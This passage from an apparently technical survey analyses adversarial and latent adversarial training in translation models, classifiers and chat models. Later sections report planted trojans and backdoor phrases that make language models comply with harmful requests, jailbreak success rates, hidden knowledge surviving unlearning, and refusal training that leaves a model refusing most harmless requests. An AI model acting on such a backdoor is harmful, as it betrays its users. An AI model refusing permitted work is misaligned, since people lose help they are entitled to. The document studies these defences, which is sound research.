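Drift and sensitivity can change independently. Suppose the pre-trained encoder maps a sentence to (3, 4) and its perturbed version to (4, 3). The sensitivity, which is the distance between the two vectors, is about 1.41. If fine-tuning rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, the vectors become (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). The drift, which is the distance the clean vector has moved, is 7.07, but the sensitivity is still 1.41, and a new linear head can extract everything it could before. If fine-tuning instead leaves the clean vector at (3, 4) and moves the perturbed one to (3.1, 3.9), the drift is zero and the sensitivity falls to 0.14.

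CreAT's attack searches for a δ to which the encoder is sensitive, and the training that follows is meant to lower that sensitivity. CreAT does nothing to limit drift, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues set out to limit it. Their derivation starts from a bound on how far each update may change the distribution of representations. They could not compute that distribution, so they substituted R3F's penalty, which limits sensitivity at the output. In practice, both methods train for stability under perturbation, R3F with random noise and CreAT with an attack.

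Low sensitivity alone does not guarantee a good encoder. An encoder that maps every sentence to (3, 4) has zero sensitivity but retains no information about the sentence. The task loss makes the encoder keep the distinctions that the current task needs, but not the others, which a later head would use.

The evidence is mixed on whether training for low sensitivity also reduces drift. Ebrahimi and colleagues' adversarial models stayed closer to the original BERT in their word predictions. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested a multilingual model, reasoning that drift during training on English would damage its other languages. Average accuracy across 15 languages on a translated version of MNLI's task rose from 80.9% to 81.2% with R3F and to 81.4% with R4F, but accuracy in Swahili fell by more than a point with both methods.

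Limiting drift directly worked much better than R3F in the one study that compared them. Razdaibiedina and colleagues penalized the distance between the old and new hidden states at a chosen layer, which raised the average score of new heads on the frozen encoder to 48.1, compared with 38.5 for R3F. A second version of their penalty allows any drift that a small network can reverse, such as the rotation in the example above. It scored 47.1, so an encoder can apparently change a good deal in fine-tuning and remain useful to other heads, provided the change can be undone.

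## Translation models: perturbing the encoder's input or the decoder's

Because a translation model's decoder has embeddings of its own, researchers can compare perturbations on the two sides of a single model.

### The three options

For a source sentence X, the model's probability of a translation Y is a product over positions j:

p(Y | X) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | y₀, …, yⱼ₋₁, X)

Here y₀ is a marker for the start of the sentence. Suppose the model is translating "a smile on your face" into German and has produced "ein Lächeln auf deinem". The decoder takes the embeddings of the start marker and these four words, attends to the encoder's output, and gives every possible next word a probability, including the correct one, "Gesicht". During training the decoder receives the correct earlier words, but in use it receives the words it has generated itself, which may be wrong.

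Let eᵢ be the embedding of the i-th source word and fⱼ the embedding that the decoder receives at step j. Sato and colleagues extend the one-step formula to both:

- Encoder side: replace eᵢ with eᵢ + ε · aᵢ / ‖a‖
- Decoder side: replace fⱼ with fⱼ + ε · bⱼ / ‖b‖

The vectors aᵢ and bⱼ are the gradients of the loss with respect to eᵢ and fⱼ. The vector a concatenates aᵢ over all positions i, and b does the same for bⱼ. The third option is to perturb both the encoder's and the decoder's inputs. Virtual adversarial training can be applied in the same three ways.

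The paper is unclear about the size of the two-sided perturbation. It defines a single bound for both sides together, but its formulas scale each side to length ε separately. If the code follows the formulas, the two-sided perturbation is √2 times as long as a one-sided perturbation, which could account for some of the two-sided attack's advantage.

### English to German

Sato and colleagues trained on about 189,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks, with ε set to 1. They tested a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Each cell gives the score on the 2013 test, then the score on the 2014 test, both averaged over five models.

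| Perturbed side | LSTM, task loss | LSTM, virtual | Transformer, task loss | Transformer, virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.73 / 23.98 | 27.73 / 23.98 | 29.15 / 25.19 | 29.15 / 25.19 |
| Encoder | 28.73 / 24.90 | 29.03 / 24.75 | 29.04 / 25.16 | 29.95 / 26.00 |
| Decoder | 27.44 / 23.71 | 27.49 / 23.20 | 28.95 / 25.75 | 29.62 / 25.88 |
| Both | 28.47 / 24.78 | 29.47 / 24.92 | 29.61 / 25.78 | 30.13 / 26.06 |

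The paper's summary of these results doesn't fully match its table. It reports that perturbing both sides consistently beat perturbing one, but for the LSTM with the task loss, perturbing only the encoder side did better on both tests. It also reports that perturbing the encoder side alone was better than perturbing the decoder side alone, but for the transformer with the task loss, the decoder side did better by 0.59 points on the 2014 test, where perturbing the encoder side didn't help at all. The virtual objective wasn't always better than the task loss either, doing worse in two of the twelve comparisons, both with the LSTM on the 2014 test.

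For the transformer with the virtual objective, the reported order holds, but the differences are small. Perturbing the encoder side gains 0.80 and 0.81 points over ordinary training. Perturbing both sides gains 0.98 and 0.87, so adding the decoder side contributes only 0.18 and 0.06. Without a measure of the spread between runs, the 0.06 gain is little evidence of a real improvement.

The overall gain from virtual adversarial training is better supported. Perturbing both the encoder's and decoder's inputs improved the transformer by 0.7 to 1.2 points on every test in four translation directions. The gains were slightly larger, 0.9 to 1.7 points, when Sato and colleagues enlarged the training data with back-translation, which uses a second model to translate extra target-language text into the source language. This suggests that the adversarial penalty does more than make up for scarce data,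 since otherwise it should have helped less with the enlarged training data.

### Making clean and noisy sentences indistinguishable

Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, began with a test of how fragile translation models are. They replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym, and about 70% of the translations changed. Their remedy trains the encoder's output directly, using a recurrent network and three losses with equal weight:

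- the usual translation loss on the clean sentence x
- the translation loss on a perturbed sentence x′, with the same correct translation
- an invariance loss, which is low when the encoder's outputs for clean and perturbed sentences look alike

The invariance loss comes from a discriminator, a small network that takes one encoder output at a time and estimates whether the sentence was clean. The discriminator learns to distinguish clean sentences from perturbed ones, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The method is "adversarial" because the two networks are trained against each other. The perturbations themselves are random. The method either replaces about a fifth of the words with words that have similar embeddings or adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every embedding.

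Unlike CreAT, which uses the encoder's output to choose the perturbation but leaves it out of the training loss, this method includes that output in the loss and chooses the perturbation without it.

Word replacement raised BLEU by an average of 1.9 points across five Chinese–English tests, and Gaussian noise raised it by 2.6. On English–German, the gains were 1.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. An ablation using word replacement measured the effect of each loss on the Chinese–English validation set.

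| Losses in use | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Clean translation only | 41.38 |
| Clean translation and invariance | 41.91 |
| Clean and noisy translation | 42.93 |
| All three | 43.57 |

The invariance loss, which stabilizes the encoder's output, adds 0.5 or 0.6 points. Training the whole model to translate noisy sentences with the ordinary loss adds much more, about 1.6 points, with or without the invariance loss. This training can also teach the decoder to tolerate shifts in the encoder's output.

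The invariance loss may also be weaker than its name suggests. A discriminator that sees one sentence at a time can only make the two populations look alike, which doesn't guarantee that x′ lands near its own x. Cheng and colleagues report that the loss settled at about 0.68 and conclude that the discriminator was guessing. They are right if 0.68 is the average of the loss's two terms, each of which is 0.69 at chance. If it is the sum, as in the printed formula, chance would be 1.39, and the discriminator was still assigning the right answer a probability of about 0.71.

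*Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (2020) adds a large perturbation to the hidden states of the target sentence, chosen to lower their cosine similarity to the source while keeping the output distribution close to the original. The model then learns to treat the source and the perturbed target as a matching pair.

### Wrong words on both sides

In a later paper, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used the gradient to choose real words instead of vectors. For a source word x with gradient g, a language model proposes ten plausible replacements, and the method picks the word x′ that maximizes

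cos( e(x′) − e(x), g )

where e is the embedding. This is the one-step attack restricted to moves that end on an actual word. The method replaces a quarter of the source words this way in the main Chinese–English setting. It then replaces half of the decoder's input words, favouring those that attend most to the altered source words, while the correct output stays the same. In the German example, the decoder might receive "ein Grinsen auf deinem" and still have to write "Gesicht".

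The paper calls the source-side perturbation the attack and the target-side perturbation the defence, though both use the same rule to choose words that should raise the loss. "Defence" refers to the purpose of the target-side perturbation, which is to prepare the decoder for its own mistakes.

The method raised BLEU by an average of 2.25 points on six Chinese–English sets. On English–German, it raised the smaller transformer's score from 27.30 to 28.34 and the larger one's from 28.40 to 30.01. In the Chinese–English ablation, the model scored 45.08 with the language-model losses but no replacements, 45.23 with source replacements only, 46.26 with target replacements only and 46.95 with both. Target replacements helped far more than source replacements, whereas Sato and colleagues mostly found the opposite when they perturbed vectors.

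The difference may arise because a wrong source word can change the correct translation, while a wrong word in the decoder's input leaves the source sentence intact for the model to use. Replacing half the source words alone lowered the score to 44.25, below that of ordinary training.

Cheng and colleagues also tested simpler methods on the same transformer. Adversarial perturbation of the embeddings, following Miyato and colleagues, gained an average of 0.76 points across the six sets. Word dropout, which sets a random tenth of the source embeddings to zero, gained 0.75. *AdvAug*, a 2020 successor to the word-replacement method, trains on mixtures of the embeddings of adversarial sentences.

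### Cheap perturbations and training time

*Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021) examines that near-tie between an attack and random deletion. Takase and Kiyono trained transformers on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and averaged BLEU over seven test sets. The adversarial method they tested is the two-sided virtual one that Kiyono had developed with Sato and colleagues. Speed is relative to ordinary training of the larger model.

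| Training method | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger model, 10% of source words replaced | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.59 | 26.88 | 17.80 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 26.72 | 27.34 | 18.08 | 0.33 |
| Word dropout | 26.67 | 27.52 | 18.56 | 1.00 |
| Random words | 26.61 | 27.57 | 18.93 | 1.00 |
| Similar words | 26.66 | 27.37 | 23.13 | 0.92 |

The attack scored highest on the smaller model, by 0.05 points, but lowest of the four perturbations on the larger one, where it tripled the training time. It also barely improved robustness to wrong words, the kind of disturbance a user could type. The comparison slightly favours the faster methods, because Takase and Kiyono chose which side to perturb using scores on the same test sets.

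With only 160,000 sentence pairs, the attack did better, scoring 36.09 against 35.22 for ordinary training and 35.64 for word dropout. Doubling the updates for the faster methods, which roughly equalized training time, brought word dropout to 36.06 and a combination of dropout and similar words to 36.22. Ordinary training was not extended, so some of that improvement may come from longer training alone.

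In classification, the matched control is a random vector of the same length as the adversarial one. These translation experiments lack such a control, since deleting a word is a much larger change than nudging its embedding. They show that an attack brings too little benefit for the time it takes, but they don't isolate the effect of optimizing the perturbation's direction.

In the larger model, random word replacement scored 27.27 on the encoder side, 26.89 on the decoder side and 27.57 on both. Virtual adversarial perturbations of the transformer gave the same order, so it probably reflects where any disturbance is useful. This casts doubt on reading Sato and colleagues' table as evidence of a weakness that only an attack can find. The order did not appear in the smaller model, however.

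### Anticipating the attack

Zuo and colleagues achieved the best translation results for an embedding attack. They perturb the inputs of both the encoder and the decoder, and their weight update accounts for how the perturbation will change with the weights.

| Training method | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English | English–German, 4.5 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
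| Attack on the task loss | 31.0 | 34.8 | 38.8 | – |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

In the first three columns, which use between 133,000 and 224,000 sentence pairs, the method gains 1.5 to 2.5 points over ordinary training. On German–English, SMART's score fell steadily as the bound rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while the new method worked well across a wide range of bounds. Evidently, a strong attack can keep a model from fitting clean text, and anticipating the attack reduces the harm.

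Zuo and colleagues didn't test word dropout or random noise. On the same German–English collection, Takase and Kiyono's best low-compute combination gained 1.0 points, about half the 2.1 gained here, although the two teams' baselines differ by half a point. This is some evidence that an attack can be worth its extra computation when data are scarce, provided the weight update accounts for how the attack changes with the weights.

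### What carries over to a classifier's head

Perturbing the input embeddings of either the encoder or the decoder affects the training of both. If the source embeddings are perturbed, training also updates the decoder, which has to translate from a displaced representation. Perturbing the decoder's embeddings also affects the encoder, because the gradient reaches it through attention. Better scores from either method could therefore come from changes in the encoder or the decoder.

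The results from perturbing the decoder's input have no counterpart in BERT, because its head has no embeddings to perturb. A translation decoder, like the word-prediction head used in pre-training, can also send gradients to the encoder in far more directions than a two-label head can.

Freezing one part of the model is more informative. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, fine-tuned four kinds of translation model on sentences with a wrong article, preposition or noun number. Training only the encoder made the models almost as robust as training the whole model, but training only the decoder did not. When the encoder was trained, the representation of a wrong word moved almost all the way to that of the correct word in most cases. Some movement was inevitable when the decoder was frozen, because only the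 encoder could change, so the difference in robustness between training the encoder and training the decoder is stronger evidence. The study covers errors in real text, which an encoder can often correct from context, but an arbitrary vector may offer no such clues.

*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) freezes the speech encoder of a speech translation model and trains the rest with the embeddings of adversarially altered words. *AdvSumm* (2025) adds PGD perturbations to the encoder's output in summarization models.

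*Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) tests a small transformer with a classification head in place of the decoder. The model compresses a sentence, sends it over a simulated noisy radio channel and reconstructs it at the other end. The attack could change each number in the embeddings or the encoder's output by up to 0.3. Reconstruction was scored from 0 to 1 by the overlap of single words. The undefended model scored about 0.71 when the embeddings were attacked and 0.10 when the encoder's output was attacked.

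They then replaced the decoder with a two-label head and retrained the model on SST-2 and Yelp reviews. This reversed the pattern, with attacks on the encoder's output leaving accuracy close to its clean level and attacks on the embeddings causing nearly all the damage. For reconstruction, adversarial training on perturbed embeddings raised the score under attacks on the encoder's output by 0.62, more than training on those attacks directly. For classification, adversarial training at either site produced a model that gave every sentence the same label. Slim and colleagues suspect that a smaller bound or more labels would prevent this. In the one small architecture they tested, the most vulnerable site depended on what came after the encoder.

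## Training against hidden-layer perturbations in classifiers and generative models

To find out whether it matters where a perturbation is applied, researchers have to compare latent adversarial training (LAT) with similar training at the embeddings or the input. Casper and colleagues made this comparison with an encoder, an image classifier and a chat model.

### Planted errors in an injury classifier

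Casper and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer encoder, to decide whether a passage describes an injury to a person. They also planted eight faults, which they call trojans, by adding eight mislabelled sentences to the training data 250 times each. One of these sentences describes a robot doctor healing a patient but is labelled as describing an injury.

A second round of fine-tuning used clean data, with no trojans or altered text, and one of three perturbations: an attack on the embeddings, an attack on layer 3, or random noise at layer 3 with the same norm as the attack. The final tests used the trojans and passages that people had written to mislead such a classifier, so an improvement would show that training on perturbed vectors helps with a different kind of problem. The score was the probability that the model ranks a random passage about an injury above a random harmless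 one.

Larger perturbations can improve robustness but reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Casper and colleagues therefore trained with several bounds and saved each model at several points. For each method, they drew a trade-off curve through the versions that no other version beat on both measures. LAT improved the area under this curve by 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did on the misleading passages, and by 1.0% more on the trojans. Its advantage was in the middle of the curve, where clean and robust performance are most evenly balanced. Elsewhere it did not always beat embedding perturbations or random noise.

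Differences this small could come from tuning. The sweep that led to layer 3 averaged three runs per layer and measured robustness on the same task, an advantage that embedding training didn't have. The trojan score is also coarse. Four sentences describe injuries and four don't, which gives only 16 pairs to rank, so one reversed pair changes the score by about 6 points.

The image experiment produced much larger differences. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, LAT's advantage over adversarial training on pixels was 68% for 18 new kinds of attack and 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. The advantage was 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image. Part of LAT's advantage on new attacks arose because training on perturbed pixels left most versions of the network more vulnerable to those attacks than before.

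The perturbation site also differed. In ResNet-50, the perturbation entered after the last block of layers, with only an averaging step and a linear head after it. We can learn little about earlier layers from a perturbation so close to the head, so the large image result is weak support for perturbing layer 3 of a text encoder.

### Planted phrases in a chat model

A chat model uses one stack of layers, with no separate encoder, to process the prompt and generate the response. A word-prediction head turns each final hidden state into next-token probabilities. LAT needs no change for such a model, but researchers can't test the encoder by replacing a small task head, as they can with a classifier.

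Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They again planted eight trojans, each a keyword followed by a fixed nonsense sentence. Then they fine-tuned the model on desirable examples alone and measured how well this removed the trojans and the undesirable behavior. For LAT, they perturbed layer 4 of 32 during this second round of fine-tuning. They ran the experiment on two conversation datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails.

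On BeaverTails, LAT removed undesirable text better than embedding perturbations did. The methods performed similarly on the Anthropic data, probably because its desirable and undesirable examples are so alike. In the trojan tests, however, embedding perturbations did better on BeaverTails and LAT did better on the Anthropic data. The eight trojans were the same for both datasets, so the ranking depends on the surrounding data in a way nobody has explained.

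With some settings and stopping times, the second round of training strengthened the trojans. This happened with LAT, with embedding perturbations and with random noise, so adversarial attacks can't be the only cause. Fine-tuning without any perturbation might have the same effect, but the comparison doesn't include it. This is a problem for a method meant to guard against unforeseen failures, because a developer who doesn't know that a trojan exists can't check whether training has strengthened it, or stop training when it is weakest.

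Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT is less predictable than embedding training and takes more effort to configure. They also found the perturbation size hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

### Perturbations with a target

Sheshadri and colleagues added their targeted attack to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The attack figures cover six tests, one of which uses plain harmful requests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

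| Training | Average attack success | Highest attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and hidden layers | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Adding perturbations to refusal training reduced the average attack success rate by more than two thirds. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, nearly three times the standard error over three runs. The true success rates may be lower in every row, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the responses their automatic grader counted as successful attacks were false positives.

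The last row combines hidden-layer perturbations with embedding perturbations and takes nine times as much computation as refusal training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden layers. The experiments on Llama-2-7B are more informative because they include a version with embedding perturbations only. Adding hidden-layer perturbations to that version improved average robustness and two of the three measures of ordinary ability, with about the same amount of computation. Another method, which trains on adversarial text, needed about 730 times as many forward and backward passes and was more robust on only one test.

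The target seems to matter. Without it, hidden-layer perturbations worked about as well as they did with it against some attacks, but much worse against others. This may be one reason LAT's advantage was so small in the earlier experiments, which had no target.

Targeted LAT also weakened backdoors (trojans) much more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models in which other researchers had planted a secret phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model to prefer harmless responses, with and without perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, but never showed it the phrase. A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. For four of the models, the average score with the phrase present was −8.6 before fine-tuning, −4.7 after fine-tuning without perturbations and 2.0 after fine-tuning with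 them. In the fifth, fine-tuning without perturbations made the backdoor stronger.

LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training, so the gain came with little loss of general knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show that the perturbations have to be applied at hidden layers, because it included neither embedding perturbations nor random noise. The attack also used knowledge of what kind of behaviour the backdoor produces, which Casper and colleagues had deliberately withheld.

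### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning experiments test more directly whether training changes a model's internal representation or only its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then tested it with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%.

They used two established unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted text, and representation misdirection (RMU) trains the hidden states for that text towards a random vector. For LAT, they added hidden-state perturbations that made the unwanted text more likely, so the model had to forget the text even under those perturbations.

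With gradient ascent, the biology score fell from 62.5% to 37.4%, and with LAT added it fell to 26.9%, close to guessing. Brief retraining on a tiny sample of the removed material then raised the score to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across both methods and both subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it.

A model can hardly learn a whole field from a tiny sample, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. LAT appears to make that knowledge harder to recover, but judged by the first test alone, the model would have seemed to have forgotten almost everything. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour but do not yet confirm it.

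Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, by 2.1 points. A separate experiment removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B. In that experiment, LAT reduced a measure of familiarity with the books from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of them, but lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

### Classifiers built on language models

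He, Lin and colleagues (2026) returned to classification in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They put a linear head on the last token's final hidden state in three language models and fine-tuned the models to classify IMDB film reviews. The setup resembles BERT with its task head, except that the layers below the head process each token using only that token and the ones before it.

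The LAT baseline perturbed the last 20 tokens of a review at one layer, with eight PGD steps. The table shows how often an attack that appended ten tokens to a review changed a correct answer, followed by accuracy on unaltered reviews. The last column gives results for a version of LAT that needs less computation.

| Model | LAT layer and bound | No defence | Embedding perturbations | LAT | Low-rank LAT |
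|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4, ε = 1.0 | 97% / 98% | 8% / 98% | 2% / 95% | 15% / 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8, ε = 1.5 | 99% / 100% | 35% / 97% | 10% / 95% | 26% / 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4, ε = 0.5 | 97% / 97% | 19% / 98% | 14% / 96% | 33% / 94% |

LAT made all three models more robust than embedding training did, but less accurate on ordinary reviews. The attack tests used 100 reviews, so the 5-percentage-point difference on Pythia is about five reviews. The difference on Qwen is too large to be due to chance.

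LAT and the embedding method differ in more than the perturbation site. LAT trained all the weights, while the embedding method trained small adapters on a compressed copy of the model. LAT also weighted the perturbed loss more heavily and concentrated its perturbation on the end of the review, where the attack adds its tokens. Any of these differences could explain some of LAT's lead.

The low-rank version freezes the model and trains a small correction to the hidden states h at one layer:

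h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R specify a small number of directions, 64 in these experiments. The correction replaces the hidden state's coordinates along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If h = (3, 4), R = (0, 1) and Wh + b = 1, the result is (3, 1). For Llama, this means training about half a million parameters instead of eight billion.

He and colleagues prove that correcting only the last token, the one the output head uses, is generally not enough. In the next layer, attention carries the displacements of earlier tokens into the last token. If nine uncorrected tokens each have an attention weight of 0.05 and the same displacement, 45% of that displacement enters the last token's weighted sum. On Pythia, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 lowered the attack's success from 61% to 26%. Corrections in very late layers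 worked badly.

Finding the perturbation accounts for about two thirds of LAT's computation. To reduce this, He and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from the feed-forward networks, ran the attack on this smaller surrogate model, and applied the resulting perturbation to the full model. They chose which neurons to remove by importance, measured as the size of a neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over a sample of the data. Together, the correction and the surrogate cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6%.

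The results depended heavily on which neurons were removed. On Pythia, the attack succeeded 33% of the time when He and colleagues had removed the least important neurons, 95% when they had removed neurons at random, and 97% when the model had no defence. Training on a perturbation in a poorly chosen direction, under the same bound, thus gave almost no protection. This is some of the clearest evidence that optimizing the direction matters at a hidden layer, although a perturbation from a damaged surrogate is not quite equivalent to random noise.

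LAT did not outperform other methods on every task. On PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against Pythia with LAT and 52% against the low-rank version. Training on adversarial text reduced the success rate to 4%. The attack adds ten tokens, which is a large change to such a short input, and small perturbations of the hidden states may not be able to approximate it.

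### Random noise at fragile layers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, trained with random noise instead of an attack. They recorded cases in which noise at a particular layer turned a model's safe response into an unsafe one. They then trained the model for only 20 steps, adding noise at that same layer and teaching the model to give its original safe response.

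The rate of unsafe responses under noise, averaged over the most fragile layer and its neighbours, fell in all six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest fall, from 57% to 22%, was in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, and the smallest, from 35% to 28%, was in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 1 to 5 points in five models and rose by 9 in the sixth.

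The models kept their ordinary abilities partly because Gu and colleagues blended the new weights with the original ones after training, choosing proportions that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA within 5 points of its starting value. The robustness figures are for the blended models, so they understate the robustness gained from training alone.

Gu and colleagues used large noise, with the same mean and spread as the hidden state it was added to, which makes the two vectors equally long. If they are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors usually are, the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed states is only about 0.71. The main test used the same kind of noise as the training. The study shows that models can learn to tolerate large random disturbances, but it doesn't show whether training on optimized perturbations would have worked better, because it didn't include that comparison.

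### The cost in ordinary answers

Refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this because a model that refuses every sensitive question can still answer exam questions. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, using 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them before targeted LAT and 99% afterward, even though the researchers had stopped training when its benchmark scores began to fall.

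Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no such effect in Llama-3-8B, which answered 99.8% of harmless requests after LAT. The requests in the later test were harder because its creators chose ones that tend to make models refuse. The two teams also used different methods to preserve ordinary behaviour. For Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues penalized changes in the model's predictions on harmless conversations. They generally found this more effective than extra fine-tuning, the method Merzouk and colleagues used.

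Merzouk and colleagues propose training on 66 statements about personality instead of 4,947 harmful requests. The model is trained to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while a perturbation pushes it to agree. The perturbation is applied at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a bound of 6. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success to nearly zero, but the model refused 66% of harmless requests.

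In their control experiments, statements unrelated to safety, shuffled answers and even reversed answers could also lower attack success, though with severe losses on a short version of MMLU. This makes low attack success harder to interpret, because a model can evidently produce fewer harmful responses by becoming worse at responding, without learning anything about harm.

They also perturbed one site at a time. Perturbing layers 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B reduced attack success the most, while perturbing the embeddings or the final layers was much less effective. This supports perturbing hidden layers rather than embeddings, but the best layers are deeper than the ones Casper and colleagues chose. Increasing the bound beyond 1 brought little further benefit.

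In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used LAT as a baseline on four models. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, again with a bound of 6, and trained for 500 steps. Their own method adjusts hidden states while the model is running, without changing the weights. They measured general ability by averaging an MMLU score, an instruction-following score and a fluency rating.

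On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods made the model about equally safe, but LAT damaged its ordinary abilities markedly more. On Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, LAT made the models safer than the other method could. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the comparison is rough. It also used the same layer numbers and perturbation bound for every model, although layer 24 is near the top of the smaller Gemma and little more than halfway up the larger one, and a perturbation of norm 6 has less effect on hidden states with larger norms. Tuning these settings for each model might have changed the results.

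### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Wu and colleagues asked whether attacks and adversarial training affect BERT's encoder or mainly its head. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question by comparing the original Llama-2-7B-chat with a version trained on perturbed embeddings and a version trained with untargeted perturbations at layer 4.

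They recorded hidden states for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed the difference within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

| Version of the model | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
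| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

LAT concentrated the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless instructions in two directions, while embedding training left the pattern largely unchanged. Abbas and colleagues had expected perturbing hidden states to spread the difference out. The result shows that LAT changes the model's representations as well as its final answers, but it doesn't show that those representations have become less sensitive to perturbations.

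Abbas and colleagues also disrupted the main direction associated with refusal and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They used directions from the model itself, the original model and the LAT model.

| Version of the model | Own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
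| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

They conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to disruption of its own direction. The LAT model differs from the original by only 3.5 points, and the 95% intervals overlap. It differs clearly from the embedding-trained model, but that model's 38.1% doesn't show real robustness, because its refusals fell to 13.7% with the LAT model's direction.

The results differ when the models are compared under the same direction. The LAT model refused more often than the other two under both the original model's direction and its own. Its direction also did the most damage to all three models, so it probably captures refusal more accurately than the other directions do. Its effect on all three is consistent with the finding that hidden-state perturbations transfer between models fine-tuned from the same weights.

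The study covers one base model and doesn't include a version trained with random noise. The concentration in two directions could therefore result from any perturbation at layer 4, adversarial or not.
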